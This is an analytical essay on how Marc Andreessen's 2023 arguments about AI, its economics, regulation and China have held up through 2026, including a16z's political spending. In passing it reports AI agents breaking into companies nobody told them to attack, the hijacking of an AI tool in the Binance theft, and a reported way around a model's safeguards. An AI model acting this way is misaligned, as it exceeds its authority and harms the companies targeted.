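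Unemployment is lower, but not for the reason Andreessen gave. The jobs come from spending on AI and from people spending more because AI shares have risen, and they would disappear if the spending stopped. Furman does expect AI to raise productivity too. In July he told Yicai that annual productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, but he dismissed the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year would be good by historical standards, but it would fall well short of the "most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time" that Andreessen said AI might bring.

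Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reported in May that data centres' demand for memory chips has made the chips expensive and is raising the price of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues found the effects large enough to raise headline inflation. The effects may fade as factories expand, but for now AI is raising prices in the lightly regulated, technology-driven part of the economy, where Andreessen said technology pushes them down every year.

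### Who gets the gains

On inequality, Andreessen argues that greed will spread AI widely. He says the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everyone can afford it, and customers "capture most of the generated value". He links to a summary of work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. His main example is Tesla, which used an expensive sports car to pay for a cheaper car, and then an even cheaper one.

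He has been largely right about access. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and by October Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many of these users pay nothing, so the benefit to them may be large but barely show in GDP, which measures free services poorly. Smith (2026) makes this kind of argument against the economist Paul Krugman in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, citing research that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast internet. Those studies cover earlier technology, so they make a similar gain from AI plausible but don't measure it.

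But wide access does not prevent concentrated wealth, since even a small share of an enormous value can be a fortune. In his own example, Elon Musk sold cars to a mass market, "becoming the richest man in the world as a result". Furman reckons that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors evidently expect these firms to keep much of what AI produces, but they may be wrong, and fierce competition could still prove Andreessen right about how the gains are divided. If AI replaced most labour, that division would matter more than anything else in his essay, because wages would no longer give people a share.

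Access also has limits that he did not foresee. In 2023 he pointed out that anyone could use state-of-the-art AI for free through Microsoft Bing or Google Bard. In November 2026 Anthropic released its best model in two forms. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic restricts Mythos because it is worried about what some customers would do with it, rather than mainly because of price. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users when it topped an independent ranking in October.

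### The fear he shares

Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks a ban would be futile, because AI is only "math and code" and will be everywhere, like air. That is fair for models that anyone can download, but less true of the leading ones. Training one can take tens of thousands of linked chips in a single data centre, as Carollo and colleagues point out. A handful of companies dominate this work in the United States, and they would be easy to find without the "black helicopters" his essay describes.

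He proposes to rely on existing law instead, and says he is "not aware of a single actual bad use" of AI that isn't already a crime. This was wrong when he wrote it, because people had been using AI for years to put real women's faces into pornography, and publishing the result became a federal crime in the US only with the Take It Down Act of 2025. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

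He did allow for new bans, writing that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use." Legislators have done roughly that, years after the harm was well known. The EU's ban, however, covers a type of product, while the crimes he lists, such as robbing a bank or hacking the Pentagon, are all acts by a person. Laws against such acts are also hard to apply when AI agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack.

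An older weakness of criminal law is that it has to reach the criminal. In late October 2026 hackers illegally took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told the Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack, whose other steps needed no AI. The case is awkward for Andreessen, who wants to push AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", because every new AI tool inside a company gives intruders something else to take over.

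Events have given more support to his second remedy, defensive AI. The Associated Press reported in November that AI now finds so many software flaws that organisations are racing to repair them. The repairs carry risks too, and the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. After finding a flaw, a defender still has to fix it on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that someone missed.

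The best defence against AI propaganda so far has been the AI company's ability to see how customers use its service. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. OpenAI could shut these accounts because the operators were using its service, but it could not have stopped them from running a model on their own computers. Andreessen suggests countering fakes with cryptographic signatures that prove where a picture or document came from. These would not depend on the AI company in this way, but they only help if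 people check the signature before they believe a leak.

Jacobs asked who would build all these defences, given how firmly Andreessen opposes government interference. Andreessen's closing plan does have governments work in partnership with private firms. Jacobs suspected this meant that the government would pay companies like the ones Andreessen invests in and never regulate them.

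## What did he want governments to do, and what happened?

Andreessen borrowed his theory about who profits when governments regulate AI from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers could sell illegal liquor while the shops were closed.

In the June essay, Andreessen moves the story to the national Prohibition of the 1920s and compares people calling for AI rules to the Baptists and the bootleggers. The Baptists sincerely fear existential risk, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money inside "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source rivals. He expects the bootleggers to win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He expects this to lead to regulatory capture, where rules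 come to serve the firms that lawmakers meant to restrain.

This suspicion was reasonable in June 2023. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had suggested in Senate testimony that a new agency should license the most capable models. If a licence takes lawyers and a year of testing to obtain, it inconveniences a large company but can put a startup out of business. Altman also said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, but a cynic would discount that as something he would say anyway.

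Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the law and are now "much, much larger". They are larger, but some of that growth came before the law, when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, during the 2008 crisis. Dodd-Frank also put its strictest demands on the largest banks. In Andreessen's favour, very few people founded new banks in the next decade, and the cost of compliance was probably one reason. Years of very low interest rates were another. The big banks survived the reform, but it is much less clear that they gained from it.

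Even when a company gains from a rule, the rule may be good. The chemical company DuPont came to support a ban on the gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, but the ban still worked.

### The plan and its author's stake

Andreessen's plan follows from this fear of capture. He wants the government neither to shelter big AI companies from competition nor to assist startups. He opposes any barriers to open source, which he values even where it loses to commercial products, because students all over the world can learn from it. He also wants governments and companies to extend their joint work on defence to malnutrition, disease and climate.

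The last part of the plan is about China. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export that system through 5G networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He borrows Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and wants American and Western AI to dominate the world, "including ultimately inside China itself".

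This proposal is hard to reconcile with his others. A government that puts its "full power" behind American AI has to decide who gets the contracts, and the biggest companies are well placed to win them. Open-source models are another problem, because anyone in China can download them too.

In his margin notes, Jacobs asked why the West could not thwart China without also enriching Andreessen. He thought it deeply ironic that Andreessen accused critics of being "paid to attack AI" when Andreessen himself makes more money the better AI does. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of this payment and reached a report by Stanford researchers that found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

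A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, and may explain why someone makes it so loudly, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Andreessen accepts this in principle, since he writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. But he would fail the standard he applies to his opponents, because if a university salary makes a researcher "probably a Bootlegger", his share in a16z's profits makes him one too.

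His advice suits his firm, which funds startups, open-source developers and defence companies. But he was arguing for fast, lightly regulated technology long before the AI boom, so he may well have invested because of his beliefs rather than the other way round.

### The Manifesto

Four months after the June essay, Andreessen restated the programme as a list of beliefs. The Manifesto begins, "We are being lied to", and then sets out what techno-optimists think about markets, energy, intelligence and abundance, in short lines that mostly start with "We believe".

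Andreessen's main aim is economic growth, which he argues can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are levelling off and resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He wants markets to direct that technology. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, but that prices reflect much of it. He rejects a universal basic income because he expects technology to create better work.

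Fortune (2023) called Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" a defence of infinite growth and a tirade against "collectivism, institutions, and risk management". Near the end, Andreessen lists his enemies, which he describes as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". As quoted by 404 Media, they include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until there is reason to think it safe. He says a campaign under such names has demoralised society for six decades.

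"Trust and safety" is an odd choice of enemy because it is the industry's name for the teams that remove child abuse material and fraud from websites, and in June he had agreed that every platform needs to remove some things. "Existential risk" is an even odder choice because he had complained that nobody would give him a testable hypothesis about it.

The Manifesto also rewrites a passage from the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's 1909 *Manifesto of Futurism*. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, and Andreessen replaces "poetry" with "technology". He also lists Marinetti among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919, a connection Vice put in its headline. Borrowing a line about art from ten years earlier doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, but it does show a taste for struggle and conquest that his economic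 argument doesn't need.

Another patron saint is "Beff Jezos", then an anonymous Twitter account and a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc's founders believed that a monoculture had captured the tech world. They wanted to speed up technology and let markets steer it. Andreessen writes, "We believe in accelerationism", but his Manifesto is about what people will gain, whereas the e/acc founders declared no special loyalty to biological life.

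### Does slowing AI cost lives?

The most quoted passage of the Manifesto is about deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics. Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". TechRadar reprinted the passage in 2026 as a quote of the day.

Part of this is right. If a technology saves lives, a delay has victims, and people who call for a pause should count them. But a pause may also prevent deaths. Suppose that AI would save *L* lives a year and a pause lasts *t* years, so that the pause costs *L* × *t* lives. Suppose too that it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills *N* people by *r*. The pause then saves lives on average if *r* × *N* is greater than *L* × *t*. For a six-month pause and a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, the break-even points are:

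| Lives AI would save each year | Cost of a six-month pause | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 lives | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 lives | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10 million | 5 million lives | 1 in 1,600 |

These numbers are small, and they leave out everyone who might be born later. Andreessen's argument can still hold if *r* is zero, as his comparison of AI to a toaster would imply, or if a pause makes things worse by letting a more reckless developer get ahead. Getting a large number by multiplying a tiny one by 8 billion is also not enough to justify a pause, since the same calculation would justify almost any precaution. Supporters of a pause need to explain what people would do in those six months to make AI safer.

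So the lives-lost argument depends on his view of the risk and cannot support it. Calling those deaths "murder" only makes the argument more inflammatory. By that standard, a regulator who waits for a new drug's trials is a murderer, yet such caution kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s.

### What readers made of it

Company founders liked the Manifesto. Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of Shopify, praised it, and so did Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, though a16z was an early investor in Coinbase. James Pethokoukis found nothing in it to disagree with. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of its roughly 108 statements. Most of his complaints were about exaggeration, but he also objected to acceleration where AI might be an existential risk.

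In *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Axios objected to little of the text but wrote that he "jumps the shark" near the end. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site generally friendly to new biotechnology, published a piece calling the manifesto "unhinged and manic". The political scientist Henry Farrell compared its refrain to the Nicene Creed. The historian Adam Tooze also read it as a statement of faith that served the interests of venture capitalists.

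The political scientist Dave Karpf made a more practical objection, arguing that optimists like Andreessen had been running the technology industry for decades, so readers should judge them by their record rather than their hopes.

The most useful reply came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and shares much of Andreessen's outlook. In *My techno-optimism*, from November 2023, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was different because it could produce minds more capable than human ones, and he denied that profit alone would lead inventors to the safest technologies. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

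Andreessen wants defensive AI developed at full speed along with everything else, whereas Buterin wants defence to get ahead. Getting defence ahead is hard because many tools help both attackers and defenders. For example, an AI that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first. In January 2025 Buterin went further and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Andreessen would call that policy murder, although Buterin started from much the same optimism as he did.

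### Little Tech and Donald Trump

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen already had the ear of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and would be a guest at Schumer's next forum on AI.

In July 2024 he and his partner openly took up electoral politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech". They repeated the argument about capture, that incumbents "wire the government" against smaller rivals, and promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party. Less than two weeks later they endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. AI was one of their main arguments, along with taxes and crypto, according to Fortune (2024).

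On the podcast, Horowitz described a dinner at which Trump told him and Andreessen that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a Chinese victory would be worse. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the exchange at length, along with their complaint that President Biden would not meet them. They had, however, met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary.

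What Biden's officials told Andreessen and Horowitz is in dispute. Horowitz said in July that the White House thought it knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. In December, after the election, Andreessen made a stronger claim, describing a government decision rather than a market forecast. He said officials had told them that the government would let only a few large companies develop AI, under its close control, and that there was no point in funding AI startups.

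The public record fits the milder version better. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but it created no licences. His Commerce Department advised in July 2024 against restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Officials may still have said something harsher in private.

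In December 2024, after Trump's victory, Fortune reported that Andreessen was spending half his time helping Trump at Mar-a-Lago and was interviewing recruits for Elon Musk's cost-cutting department. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Andreessen's access is easier to show than his influence. Trump had already promised in December 2023, months before the dinner, to cancel the order. Some officials in the new government did hold views similar to Andreessen's. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vice President JD Vance suggesting that AI companies that ask for regulation may want to crush future competitors, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accusing "doomers" of a strategy of regulatory capture. Both men were making the bootlegger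 argument, but they could have reached it without reading Andreessen.

### Money and the midterms

In August 2025 a16z and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that it started with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards.

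The two fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is hard to call a clear victory for Andreessen's side, given Lasher's position and the fact that more AI money supported Bores than opposed him.

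By autumn the industry had become cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest spending in such a race, $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future, backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern across $250 million of crypto and AI money. The groups won where their candidates were safe anyway, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Candidates may still avoid the subject of AI because they fear the next $100 million of spending, an effect that election results don't measure.

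One critic was John O'Farrell, a16z's first general partner, who attacked the firm's political spending in a guest essay in June (Miller, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation*).

Leading the Future's main demand is federal pre-emption, a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The case for it is fair, since a startup can't afford to follow 50 different laws and a large company can. But Congress has no rulebook to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order to set up a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout* called this an attempt to "burn down the guardrails". The order can't override the state laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

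Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June compromise by a House Republican and a House Democrat. It would pair the freeze on state AI laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) showed both sides still fighting over preemption.

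### The order of 12 June

Trump's government then went further than Biden's had. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and officials drafted an order for the government to test advanced models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg talked Trump out of signing it on 21 May. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the testing. Andreessen sits on the board of Zuckerberg's company, Meta, but the report doesn't name him among the lobbyists.

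Trump signed a version in early June under which testing was supposed to be voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

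Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, Techdirt reported. By November, the public could use a successor to Fable, Fable 5.2.

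Techdirt, a technology blog fiercely hostile to Trump, had predicted this turn. In May, its post *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* recalled that Andreessen had described Biden's approach as tyranny beyond anything the Communists and Fascists had imagined. Biden's testing had been voluntary and run by standards experts, whereas under Trump's plan intelligence agencies might decide which models could be released.

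Techdirt's comparison has support from people closer to Andreessen's politics. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the vetting was "not voluntary at all". Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, called it a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the government. Techdirt has less support for its claim that Andreessen and Horowitz never cared about policy and only wanted a president who returned their calls. Its main evidence is an interview in which another investor, Jason Calacanis, explained how Silicon Valley thinks, which is weak evidence of these two men's motives. Their silence is better evidence, since at the end of June Techdirt could find no public sign that either regretted his choice.

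A more charitable reading is that Horowitz had already allowed for some regulation. He said in 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", and a model that can break into critical systems might qualify. Neither he nor Andreessen offered this explanation, which makes it harder to accept.

### Large firms, China and the voters

Andreessen's forecast that regulation would entrench the big AI companies has not come true so far. A handful of firms lead the field, but they got there while the United States had hardly any AI law. The enormous cost of computing power better explains their lead.

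The big firms also did not behave as the theory predicts. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did a16z, and the governor vetoed it. The milder law he signed a year later puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic is the closest fit for the bootlegger, since it leads the market and pays for a campaign for tighter rules. But in June 2026 the government turned off its best product. Andreessen's more general worry, that officials would pick winners, looks stronger after the GPT-5.6 episode, when a few companies got a model their competitors could not use.

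He was right that the race with China would be close, and he saw early that open models mattered, but he did not foresee that China would lead in them. By October 2025 an a16z partner was calling open-source AI "China's game right now", according to a Fortune headline. American regulation does not explain that lead well, because Washington had not banned open models when the Chinese ones pulled ahead. The leading American companies kept their best models closed because they sell access to them.

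Most Americans already did not share his view of regulation when he published the Manifesto. In an Ipsos poll a month later, more than 70%, Democrats and Republicans alike, favoured standards for testing AI and ensuring its safety. In an earlier Ipsos poll, 83% did not trust AI companies to develop it responsibly. A majority can be wrong about a risk, so the polls don't show that he is mistaken about AI. But he associated the wish for restrictions with "coastal elites", when it was common in both parties. In November 2026, as Stan reported, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.
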